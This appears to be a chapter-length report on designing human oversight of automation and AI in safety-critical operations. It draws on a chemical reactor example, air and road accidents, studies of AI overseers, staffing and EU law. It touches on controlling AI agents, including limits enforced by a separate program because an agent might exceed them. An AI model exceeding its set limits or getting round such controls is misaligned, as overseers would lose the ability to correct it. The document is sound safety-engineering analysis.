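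The plant gets fewer misses and false trips with three sensors than with one. But it loses this benefit if a technician miscalibrates all three in the same way.

The trip also has to be independent of normal control. Suppose the temperature controller fails dangerously once every ten years and the trip fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the two are independent, the reactor runs away about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose they share a temperature sensor, and that it causes one in ten of the controller's failures. In those cases the trip receives the same false reading and does nothing, so the reactor runs away about once a century. Shared power supplies, networks and software can also make the controller and the trip fail together.

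A learned model doing the trip's job would need its own sensors, a guaranteed response time and a safe response to readings unlike its training data. Engineers would have to freeze it, because retraining could change its behaviour. They would also need strong evidence that it works. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands would take about 3,000 representative tests without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A plant with one cooling failure a year can't collect that many real cases. Simulated cases count only if they include the unusual failures that matter most, and each new version of the model would need its own tests.

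If a learned model has any role in shutdown, it should only be able to request an extra trip, never to delay or block the fixed trip. Even then, the plant has to accept the disruption its false requests cause.

### AI that proposes, waits for a veto or acts within limits

Most proposals for AI in nuclear control rooms leave the decision to a person. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a research prototype, tried on a simulator, for a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. One part of the software finds the route through the control screens that a procedure requires. Another simulates the operator's thinking to predict how long the steps will take, and a language model helps estimate the probability of human error. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. When the risk is low, the software may help the operator navigate the screens. When the risk is high, it can only suggest an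 action and explain the risk, and the operator has to approve the action.

The gate requires human approval when the operator is most likely to be overloaded, which is also when her approval is least useful. A second person could check the suggestion, or the software could fall back on a response that engineers had prepared. The error estimate is also slow. It can take up to 150 seconds, which would use up 2.5 of the 12 minutes in the chemical reactor.

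The experiment used three graduate students according to one passage of the paper and six according to another. Its results cover predicted workload and the time needed for tasks, but not whether the gate would stop a dangerous suggestion.

*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier prototype that uses a map of the simulator's screens to click through them and carry out a procedure. The software was faster than six graduate students on all five tasks, and the students made two errors on one of the steps. But all 29 steps involved checking a reading, such as a pressure or a flow, so the results are little evidence that software should operate valves. Because software that can click on a reading may also be able to click on a control, a plant should give it an account that cannot send commands.

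A screen that asks for approval may give the operator less power than it appears to. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the mathematics of computation to classify what a person can do. They model the machine as a program that can put questions to a human. A question is "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, and the option to stop the machine doesn't count. This gives three arrangements:

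| Arrangement | Real questions | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The monitor proposes the standby pump, and the operator accepts or rejects it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The monitor lists three remedies, and she chooses one |
| Involved interaction | Several | She reports what the field operator found, the monitor revises its diagnosis, and they continue |

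By this test, an accept-or-reject screen gives the operator only a veto. That can still be valuable, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine is a crucial safety role. But a supplier shouldn't describe such a screen as joint decision-making.

When an AI acts unless someone vetoes it, silence counts as consent. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to notice a message, 60 to understand it and 5 to cancel the action. That adds up to 85 seconds, so a 30-second window gives her no real control and a 90-second window gives her barely enough time. If the process can't wait 90 seconds, the team should automate the action and stop counting her veto as protection. She also can't veto an action she never saw, so the software should confirm that the message reached a working screen.

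The third arrangement, AI that acts within fixed limits, is already in use. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes several AI agents that control a unit for removing acid gas in Saudi Arabia. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the supplier, Yokogawa, then introduced them one section at a time. The plant's safety and interlock functions stayed intact. The companies' preliminary results concern efficiency rather than safety. They report savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gas, and about 5% in power. The companies also report that operators intervene less often, but this means the operators get less practice.

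Limits on an AI agent's actions have to cover their total effect as well as each step. An agent allowed to change the feed by 2% at a time can change it by about 20% in ten steps. A separate program should enforce the limits, because the agent might exceed them.

### Überlingen: two instructions in seven seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a conventional collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, describes the last 50 seconds before the collision in detail.

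| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; both start to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advice; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds once in Zurich, and nobody hears it |
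| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. They might have avoided each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, although he had spoken too late to guarantee the required separation.

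The BFU named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS advice as the immediate causes. It also found that the international rules for TCAS, and the national and company instructions based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew had to decide within seconds whether to follow the controller or TCAS.

The controller couldn't see what TCAS had told either crew. His radar couldn't have shown the Boeing descending until 20 seconds before the collision, when it was probably too late for him to prevent it. He was working alone because his managers had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights. Technicians had switched off the main phone system for planned work, and the backup didn't function as expected. The visual conflict alert was also unavailable, and nobody had told him. It would have warned him roughly 2.5 minutes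 before the collision, early enough to separate the aircraft without TCAS.

An expert assigned to help controllers during the technical work was in the room, but the controller took him for another technician. The controller's assistants had no training in monitoring traffic. They might have called for help, but some didn't believe they had the power to advise and kept their opinions about operations to themselves because controllers might think they were overstepping their role.

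International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it, but a rule doesn't guarantee that they will. *Final Report no. 2165*, by the Swiss investigators (SAIB), covers a near-collision between an Airbus and a business jet in June 2011. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew first followed TCAS, then obeyed the controller instead. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

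### The 737 MAX: one sensor, repeated action

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which was conventional software, not AI, and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

A sensor on the aircraft gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators KNKT, MCAS relied on that sensor alone, and the function was "undisclosed". The previous flight had similar problems, but its crew reported the defect incompletely and the fault remained. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* describes how the pilots of the flight that crashed struggled for control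 while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

The final report lists nine contributing factors, one of which was reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Bellamy (2019) adds poor training, incomplete reporting by pilots and weak oversight of the design's certification. A second sensor might therefore not have prevented the crash by itself, but it could have revealed the false reading. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar malfunction, killing 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

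### Rules for the reactor

The two cases suggest rules for priority, sensors and override.

If the AI monitor recommends keeping the standby pump off while fixed logic is starting it, the operator shouldn't have to work out which to believe. The procedure should settle the priority in advance. It could favour the fixed logic unless the operator has direct evidence of a leaking coil. The AI monitor should also receive the logic's commands so that it doesn't keep recommending the opposite, and the crew should practise handling this conflict.

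**The number of sensors needed depends on the safe response to a disagreement.** With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is right. Two sensors are enough for an optional function such as saving energy, which can stop when they disagree. An automatic shutdown, or trip, has to keep working during a disagreement, so it needs a third sensor or a rule that either of two can trip the reactor.

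**An override should last until the operator releases it.** If she stops the standby pump because she sees signs of a leak, the logic must not restart it 30 seconds later. The pump should stay off while her override is in force, and the screen should show that it is. The override doesn't affect the trip, so she can still rely on it. Automation should also stop and call for help after acting twice without the expected result, since repeated failure suggests that its information is wrong.

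### Handing control back

In *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, Merat and Louw (2020) consider responsibility, authority and the ability to do the task when automation and a driver exchange control. A handover can transfer responsibility and authority to the driver instantly, but the driver may need time to regain the ability to do the task.

In a simulator study, automated driving failed without warning. In one drive, participants only watched the road and read message signs. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control and left their lane significantly more often. Their eye movements after the failure were also more erratic.

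A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows that a warning can come too late to help. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the crash from the official US investigation. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an employee behind the wheel. Its software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before impact. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

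The software could have alerted her when it first failed to identify what was ahead, which would have given her about 5 seconds to react. Alerting that early would also have produced more false alerts. Plant managers face the same tradeoff when they decide how uncertain an AI system may become before it calls for a person.

Takeover times from driving studies don't belong in a plant's time budget. Merat and Louw point out that driving is continuous, while operators can stop and restart some control room tasks. A driver can see the road and usually has to steer or brake within seconds, whereas an operator has to infer the state of a hidden process and may need minutes to choose a remedy. But the operator also has written procedures, colleagues and more training. Distraction and silent failures would probably slow her down too, but the plant has to test its own crews to find out by how many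 minutes. Even for driving, Merat and Louw say that nobody has found a widely applicable solution.

The reactor team can still plan when the AI system warns the operator. Suppose the system is allowed to cut the feed by up to 20 percentage points to control the temperature, and is cutting it by 1 point a minute. If it calls the operator when the cut reaches 20 points, the reactor will trip 4 minutes later. She needs 5 minutes, 4 to diagnose the problem and 1 to act, so she loses the batch. If it calls her when the cut reaches 10 points, she has 14 minutes before the trip.

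When it calls, the screen should show what the AI has done, how much of its authority is left, which readings disagree and how many minutes remain. The AI should continue until she confirms that she has taken control, unless its readings are suspect, in which case it should hold its last safe setting. If nobody confirms within a minute, the call should go to the supervisor, and the plant should begin a prepared shutdown before the trip has to act.

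Practice should include failures with no warning. In a simulator, the trainer could freeze the AI's input while its screen still looks normal, then measure how long the crew takes to notice, diagnose the fault and restore cooling. A crew that only practises announced handovers may be good at accepting control but slow to notice when it needs to take over.

### Responsibility without power

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the damage and protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues apply her term to human oversight in general and describe the Uber employee as a scapegoat. They object that legal liability fell on her and not on the company, although the investigation had found a poor safety culture there. She may well have been careless, but the company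 had also expected her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake for as long as the car drove itself.

| Person | Responsible for | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Controller near Überlingen | Keeping the aircraft apart | A visual alert, working phones and knowledge of the TCAS advice |
| Lion Air pilots | Flying the aircraft safely | Knowledge of the function that was pushing the nose down |
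| Uber employee | Stopping the car in an emergency | A warning early enough to act on |

Involving people more can give them more influence but make it harder to work out what went wrong. As Chiodo and colleagues explain, if a person and a machine exchange ten questions and answers, investigators can follow the reasoning more easily but may not be able to tell which answer caused the failure. An accept button makes responsibility look clear even if the person who pressed it understood very little, so a plant shouldn't choose one for that apparent clarity. It should record what the operator saw, what she entered and what the software did next.

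For each responsibility, the reactor team can check whether the person who holds it sees the problem in time, understands it, has a working control and can use it without punishment. If an operator has 30 seconds to veto an action that takes 60 seconds to understand, she can't reasonably be responsible for letting it proceed. The engineer who set the time limit and the manager who approved it had more power over the outcome. Legal duties may divide responsibility differently, but she would still have too little time to understand the action.

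### Whether a person should have the final say

People can respond to conditions no designer foresaw, and they can stop automation acting on false information, as the Lion Air pilots needed to. They can also weigh harms the software doesn't measure, such as the danger to a technician standing beside the reactor. The industry viewpoint in POWER treats final human authority as a requirement for industrial AI.

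People can be wrong to overrule a machine. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, the Tupolev's captain used his authority to follow the controller and rejected correct advice from the collision-avoidance system. Nobody can usefully approve an emergency shutdown in the last few seconds before an accident. A tired or overloaded operator may also make worse decisions than the automation she overrules.

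After long periods of automation, it would be better for a plant operator to keep her authority to intervene and maintain her ability through practice. Merat and Louw suggest that giving people less authority after such periods seems sensible, since their attention and skill decline, but the operator could then lose the power to intervene just when a long-hidden fault appears. The team can still restrict particular actions, such as a large manual change to the feed within a minute of a handover.

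People should have the final say over reactor decisions that allow time for thought, including what limits to set on the AI, whether to start a batch and when to restart after a trip. The operator should always be able to shut the reactor down, but she shouldn't be able to block the trip while the temperature is rising. If maintenance requires someone to disable the trip, a second qualified person should approve it beforehand, and the reactor should stay out of service until the trip works again.

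That rule depends on the automatic stop leading to a safer state. A train driver with a fire on board may need to override an automatic brake to get out of a tunnel. Where stopping can add danger, designers should give the override to the person who can see the danger, and test whether that person can use it in time.

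## Making the overseer's role a workable job

The reactor operator can start the pump, open the emergency valve and shut the process down. But her role was designed for emergencies, and most of her work will be routine, so she may still have a job that nobody could do well for twelve hours.

Suppose the company gives the overseer whatever the software can't or may not do alone, without designing the job. In a 12-hour shift, she acknowledges 36 messages from the AI monitor and approves 24 small changes to the feed, and each of these takes 2 minutes. She also copies 12 sets of readings into a log, at 10 minutes each. These tasks take 4 hours, and she spends the other 8 watching.

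### Five tests of a job

The team can use work design research to examine a job before anyone has to do it. In *The SMART model of work design*, Parker and Knight (2024) sort the features of good work into five categories: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. The operator's job of doing leftover checks falls short in all five.

| Category | What it includes | The leftover job | A possible change |
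|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks and skills, information to process, problems to solve | She repeats three kinds of check 72 times a shift | Rotate her between the control room, field rounds and reviews of past alerts |
| Mastery | Feedback from the job and from others, a clear role | She never learns whether the messages she accepted were right | Have the engineer report back every week, and write down what her approval means |
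| Autonomous | Discretion over decisions, timing and methods | The software sets the order and pace of her work | Let her choose when to do routine checks and which readings to compare |
| Relational | Support from others, work that matters to people, contact with those it helps | She works alone, and the field operator gets his tasks from an app | Have the two of them plan the rounds and discuss each fault together |
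| Tolerable | Little overload, and little conflict between roles or between work and home | She has hours of quiet, then several jobs at once, and managers want both fast approvals and careful checks | Hold back routine messages during a fault, and state which demand comes first |

Some of these changes conflict with safety. An operator alone in the control room can't leave for a field round, so rotation needs a second qualified person. The operator should have discretion over routine checks, but not over the first actions after a loss of cooling.

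Parker and Knight found initial support for the five categories in a survey of 1,107 working people and again in a second sample of 709. They then surveyed 573 people three times. Each category predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through effects such as finding the work meaningful. In a third study, of 108 employees, scores on some categories correlated with leaders' ratings of performance.

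These studies are reasonable evidence about satisfaction but weaker evidence about performance, because none of them measured missed alarms or accidents. A satisfied operator can still overlook a stuck flow meter. The team can use the model to find faults in a job, but has to measure separately how well operators detect problems. Comcare's *Work design and the SMART framework*, guidance from an Australian government agency, advises employers to consider the model when they introduce new systems, which for the reactor means before the staffing plan is final.

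### Overseers who did the AI's work again

Two recent studies look at the job of overseeing AI itself, though both took place in universities. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 people with grading experience, half of them in computer science and half in psychology. An AI system had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and participants had 20 minutes to check its work, which left less than 15 seconds per answer for anyone who read them all.

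Most of them nevertheless began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI but slipped back into grading because the answers looked like the exams they used to grade.

What people looked for also affected how they felt. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about only taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail and had a better experience.

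The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. They added ways to sort the answers, for example by the AI's confidence, and reminders to take a break or stop. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, and one of these also separated finding errors from fixing them. Faas and colleagues drew on the workshops and the SMART model to derive twelve design considerations, two or three for each category. Nobody tested whether the paper designs would help people find more errors.

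### Three months of reviewing an AI assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

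By the first workshop, the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. Several also felt cut off from the students. The tutors had few complaints about workload or freedom. In week 9, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting cases, but the work still felt repetitive |
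| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It gave them a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on their feedback | They valued it but wanted comments more often |
| A button for saving conversations | They discussed it little, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Tutors used them to correct problems directly, but felt little contact because students couldn't reply |
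| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors saw more point in the work, but wanted continuous improvement |

In the questionnaires, mastery scores then rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Relational scores stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though the tutors had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked. That is plausible, but only eight people used the new interface, and only for about three weeks, so chance could explain either result.

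Two problems remained that no interface could solve. The tutors' feedback had changed the assistant only once, so most of their effort had no visible effect. They also had no agreed standard for good behaviour. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. A better display could reveal such contradictions, but someone in charge of the course had to decide how the assistant should behave.

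### What carries over to a plant

The tutors' task is much like that of an engineer who reviews a month of alerts from the reactor's AI monitor. Both read records after the event, choose which ones to examine, and may never see the benefit. The engineer would probably also want a good filter, colleagues to discuss odd cases with, and evidence that the reviews lead to changes.

The engineer also needs an agreed definition of a hit. Suppose the monitor gave a warning before 40 of 50 alarms, but 10 of those warnings came less than a minute before the alarm. Its hit rate is 80% if late warnings count and 60% if they don't. If two engineers take turns doing the monthly review and count differently, the monitor will appear to improve or decline every month. The process safety engineer should settle the definition before the first review.

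The results apply less directly to the control room. Faas and colleagues expect real-time oversight to be uneventful, whereas the tutors' work was repetitive. They also expect overseers to have less freedom over timing but to see the effects of their interventions more easily. Leaving out the accept button made sense for grading because a late correction did little harm, but a reactor operator has to be able to act at once.

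The habit of redoing the AI's work probably carries over. If the operator spent 4 minutes on her own diagnosis for each of the monitor's 36 messages, she would use 144 minutes of her shift. The procedure should specify which messages need a full diagnosis and which need only a glance at an independent reading.

Oversight was also a small part of the tutors' jobs, and they had students and colleagues to talk to during the rest of the week. An operator who oversees automation all day doesn't get that relief, so the same weaknesses could affect her more. Neither study included night shifts, physical danger or a process that would go out of control if someone responded late.

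### Small units that people direct

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic, proposes to change how work is divided between people and AI, which a better interface alone doesn't do. Dettling and colleagues, who work on the project, argue that people can't properly supervise a large autonomous system they don't understand. They would replace such a system with many small units, called primitives, each simple enough for a person to follow. The units would carry out their own tasks, while people would set the strategy and priorities and decide when to use each unit.

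A good unit has to meet three criteria. The table applies them to two tasks from railway disruption management, used earlier as examples of a poor and a good candidate for AI.

| Criterion | What it requires | "Select the best rerouting strategy" | "Identify trains affected at this place and time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of purpose | People see at once what the unit is for | Unclear, because "best" could mean several things | Clear to anyone handling the disruption |
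| Process transparency | People can follow the steps from input to result | Poor, because the task mixes several actions and trade-offs | Good: it selects trains whose planned route crosses the section in that period |
| Granularity | The unit is a complete action, neither too large nor too small, that combines well with others | Too large | About right |

To find such units, the team starts with the smallest subtasks in a hierarchical task analysis and rates each one low, medium or high on several indicators for each criterion. If a subtask doesn't rate high on all three criteria, the team tries the next level up, and continues until it finds one that does.

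If a line is blocked, for example, a traffic controller might decide to protect commuter trains for the next hour and let freight wait. One unit would list the affected trains, a second would find free platforms, and a third would calculate the delays under her plan. She would then adjust the plan and run the third unit again. This job would give her more variety and discretion than approving a finished timetable, as well as practice in making the trade-offs.

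However, she may understand each unit but not how they work together. Ten units form 45 pairs, any of which might interact badly. Dettling and colleagues recognise this risk, and their criteria cover hidden side effects and the mental effort of managing combinations. Also, a unit simple enough to follow may not need AI. For example, conventional software can select trains by route and time.

Directing several units also takes time, so the approach looks better suited to planning a start-up or reorganising a timetable than to the reactor's 12-minute emergency. The 2026 paper reports no empirical test, and the project team plans to evaluate system performance and human acceptance later.

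### Three layers of oversight

An operator can't watch the reactor, study six months of alerts and check that the plant is following its own rules in the same hour. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight of AI into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns and change the AI, the task or the organisation. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual obligations.

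They also ask whether overseers have the right information, can notice what matters in it and can interpret it correctly. Overseers then need the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action to take. The team could assign the layers for the reactor as follows. The times are invented starting points.

| Layer | Role | Information needed | Action | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Control room operator | Temperature, flow, conflicting readings, what the AI has changed | Change settings, take the AI out of service, shut the reactor down | Continuous, with no duty that she can't drop |
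| Real-time | Field operator | Condition of the pump and valves, safe routes, what the control room sees | Check equipment, report, stop the process if there is danger | Reachable all shift |
| Real-time | Shift supervisor | Who is available, which equipment is out of service | Move people, refuse to start a batch | A few minutes each hour, and free to help in a fault |
| Systemic | Control engineer | Alerts, missed faults, overrides, test results, changes to the process | Change thresholds, restrict or replace the AI | One day a week |
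| Systemic | Training lead | Simulator results, time since each person last practised | Change the exercises, require more practice | Half a day a week |
| Compliance | Process safety manager | Overdue tests, unapproved changes, disabled protection, incident reports | Suspend use of the AI until someone corrects the problem | One day a month, and after every incident |

One person can hold several roles only if the schedules don't conflict. A control engineer who is also on call for three other units will probably drop the weekly review first. There may be nobody from the systemic layer on site at night, so the operator needs the authority to take the AI monitor out of service without calling anyone.

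The layers also have to exchange information. When the operator reports a missed fault, the engineer should tell her within a set time what caused it and what will change. Otherwise she is in the same position as the tutors, whose feedback seemed to disappear.

Appointing more overseers doesn't always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. The same could happen if an alert goes to both the operator and the supervisor, so the procedure should specify who answers it and when it passes to the other.

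### Staffing and the shift handover

Staffing one of these roles day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. If an operator works 1,800 hours a year after leave and sickness, five operators, with 9,000 hours between them, appear to be enough.

After covering every shift, the five operators have 240 hours a year left over between them. Shift handovers take about 243 hours a year, with two shift changes a day and a paid overlap of 20 minutes at each. That leaves no time for simulator training, reviews with the engineer or helping to test a new version of the monitor. A sixth operator would give each person about 300 hours a year for such work and would also allow the rotation that makes the job more varied.

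If the business case counted only hours at the control desk, cutting the sixth operator would look like a saving. The sponsor should therefore put the training and review hours in the same budget as the software. The staffing plan also has to cover peaks in workload, such as when the standby pump fails.

The overlap between shifts is easy to cut because on most days nothing goes wrong without it. Operators may come in early anyway, as those Bainbridge observed did, but a company that relies on this can lose the overlap if, for example, the bus timetable changes.

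With AI in the control room, a shift handover has to cover the state of the software as well as the process. The outgoing operator should tell her replacement:

- which equipment and sensors are out of service or doubtful
- which overrides are in force, and why
- what the AI has changed, and how much of its authority is left
- whether anyone has altered a threshold or installed a new version
- what she is worried about, even if no alarm has sounded.

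Software could draft a handover summary from the log, but the summary can't include a suspicion that nobody entered. If the outgoing operator thinks the flow meter has been slow since midnight, she may mention it in conversation but never type it. The incoming operator should look at the main trends and describe the state of the reactor in her own words before reading the summary. The outgoing operator can then correct her while both are still in the room.

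### Keeping skills in use

Automation removes the practice operators used to get from manual work, so the plant has to schedule it. During steady running, an operator could control the temperature by hand for an hour every week to relearn how quickly the reactor responds, with an experienced colleague beside her and the automatic trip in service. The plant shouldn't do this during start-up or while the standby pump is out for repair.

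Manual practice can't prepare operators for a leaking coil or a stuck sensor, so they also need a simulator. The training lead can decide how often they practise by measuring how quickly they diagnose faults. If operators take 4 minutes to diagnose a fault after three months without practice but 7 minutes after six months, they should practise every three months.

The AI's advice in the simulator should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. If it is wrong in every session, operators will learn to reject it in training, and their scores will be a poor guide to how they would perform in the control room. Some sessions should have no AI at all. The field operator and supervisor should take part too, because a crew may diagnose a fault quickly and then lose two minutes deciding who calls whom.

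Experience seems to matter a good deal in oversight. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on the subject, mostly about conventional automation and semi-autonomous vehicles and ships. In a 2018 study of remote ship monitoring cited in the review, experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms. The review's literature search dates from November 2022, so it can't show whether the same is true of people who work with recent AI.

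New operators used to learn to diagnose faults by working on routine ones, which are the ones AI handles best. Suppose a novice needs to diagnose about 150 faults to become competent. At 50 a year, this takes three years, but if the AI monitor handles 45 of those 50, it takes 30 years.

The plant can let the novice diagnose some of those faults herself without switching the monitor off. If 30 of the 45 develop slowly, the software can hide its diagnosis until she has recorded her own. She then diagnoses 35 faults a year, and another 15 in the simulator bring her back to 50. Simulated faults can replace real ones only if they are as messy. An experienced operator should also go through her mistakes with her.

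Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, offer a method, also from AI4REALNET, for checking a proposed job for this problem. Each subtask is rated low, medium or high on whether people regularly use the knowledge it requires, and on whether they gain experience, reflect on it and try out what they have learned. If a job scores badly, the team changes what the AI does before designing the interface, because a good interface can't fix a role that people can't perform.

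Their example is a fictitious heating and ventilation company. If AI analyses all the data about a building, the staff lose the background they need to judge whether its design requirements make sense. In a better arrangement, a person proposes several heating systems and states what she expects of each, and the AI lists the evidence for and against. The reactor's novice could work the same way on slow faults, naming a likely cause and asking the monitor for readings that contradict it.

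Faas and colleagues noticed a drawback of this with the tutors. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the AI assistant, but people who learn their trade from a system may come to share its errors. Novices should therefore also learn from experienced operators and by opening up failed equipment.

### When the control room moves ashore

Aker BP's Yggdrasil oil and gas development in the North Sea will change these jobs further. According to a viewpoint in POWER by a vice president of Siemens Energy, one of the project's suppliers, staff in Stavanger will run three platforms more than 150 kilometres offshore. Two will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP hopes to leave the third, Hugin A, empty for periods as well. The company plans to start production in 2027 and to use AI for tasks such as detecting anomalies and scheduling work. Starting the platforms with one button is a longer-term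 aim.

This is a supplier's description of the plans, so it can't show how well the jobs will work. But the distance alone will change several of those jobs.

| Role | On a staffed platform | With the control room ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Control room operator | Can ask a colleague to look at a pump, and may feel a vibration herself | Relies on instruments, cameras and the communication link, but can go home after a shift |
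| Field operator | Knows one platform from daily rounds | Travels out for planned work, and may have to know several platforms less well |
| Engineer | Often advises from a distance | Can sit beside the operator and discuss a doubtful reading |
| Planner | Adjusts the day's work with the crew on board | Has to fit repairs into visits, perhaps from an AI-generated plan |

The move should reduce people's exposure to offshore hazards, which is a large benefit. It could also make the operator's job more tolerable and give her more contact with engineers. But she would lose the field operator as a quick, independent check on the instruments. A helicopter flying at 250 kilometres an hour takes 36 minutes to cover 150 kilometres, not counting the time to prepare and board. Nobody could fly out to check during a 12-minute fault, so the platform would need more independent sensors, and its automatic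 trips would have to work even if the link to shore failed.

Saghafian and colleagues report similar problems with ships monitored from land, where overseers find it harder to understand the situation accurately. They conclude that designers have to plan remote work as a new kind of job, because moving the old displays to another building isn't enough.

Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies here too, because someone who joins the control room in ten years might never have stood beside a failing compressor. A company could send every new operator out with the maintenance crews for several weeks before she starts in the control room, and again each year. It could include that time in the staffing plan from the start.

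## What laws and regulators require

The law settles in advance some of what the reactor team has treated as design choices in its staffing plan, stop buttons and trip. Legal duties depend on the country, the industry and the company's role. The plant owner is responsible for the safety of the process, the employer for the people who work on it, and the supplier for the product as sold. The owner and the employer are usually the same company.

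Only laws and licences are binding on their own. A standard becomes binding when a law, licence or contract requires it, though inspectors may also treat it as the benchmark for good practice.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | Supplier (14); organisation using the AI (26) |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applicable from January 2027 | Manufacturer |
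| US reactor staffing rules | Law | Plant owner |
| NUREG-0711 | Guidance for NRC reviewers | In effect, anyone applying for a licence |
| Canadian, UK and US principles on nuclear AI | Guidance | Developers and plant owners |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Standards | Suppliers and plant owners |
| Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act | Law | Employers and suppliers |

### When the EU counts AI as high-risk

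The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* describes one way a system can fall into this category. The system must be either a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws or such a product itself, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. Those laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, so AI sold as part of a pressure vessel's protection could qualify.

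The other route to high-risk status is a list of uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. A nuclear power station could come under electricity supply. Chemical works, mines and railways aren't among the listed infrastructure, so an AI monitor that a chemical company builds for its own reactor may not be high-risk.

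Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or user assistance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

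Advisory systems are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and the consultation on them closed in June, before the new definition became law. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they exclude infrastructure AI that is merely informative. But if power station operators have stopped scanning the trends because a monitor does it for them, and the monitor misses a cooling failure, people could be in danger even though it only gave information. A plant using such a system should record why it thinks the system is or isn't high-risk, because an authority may later disagree.

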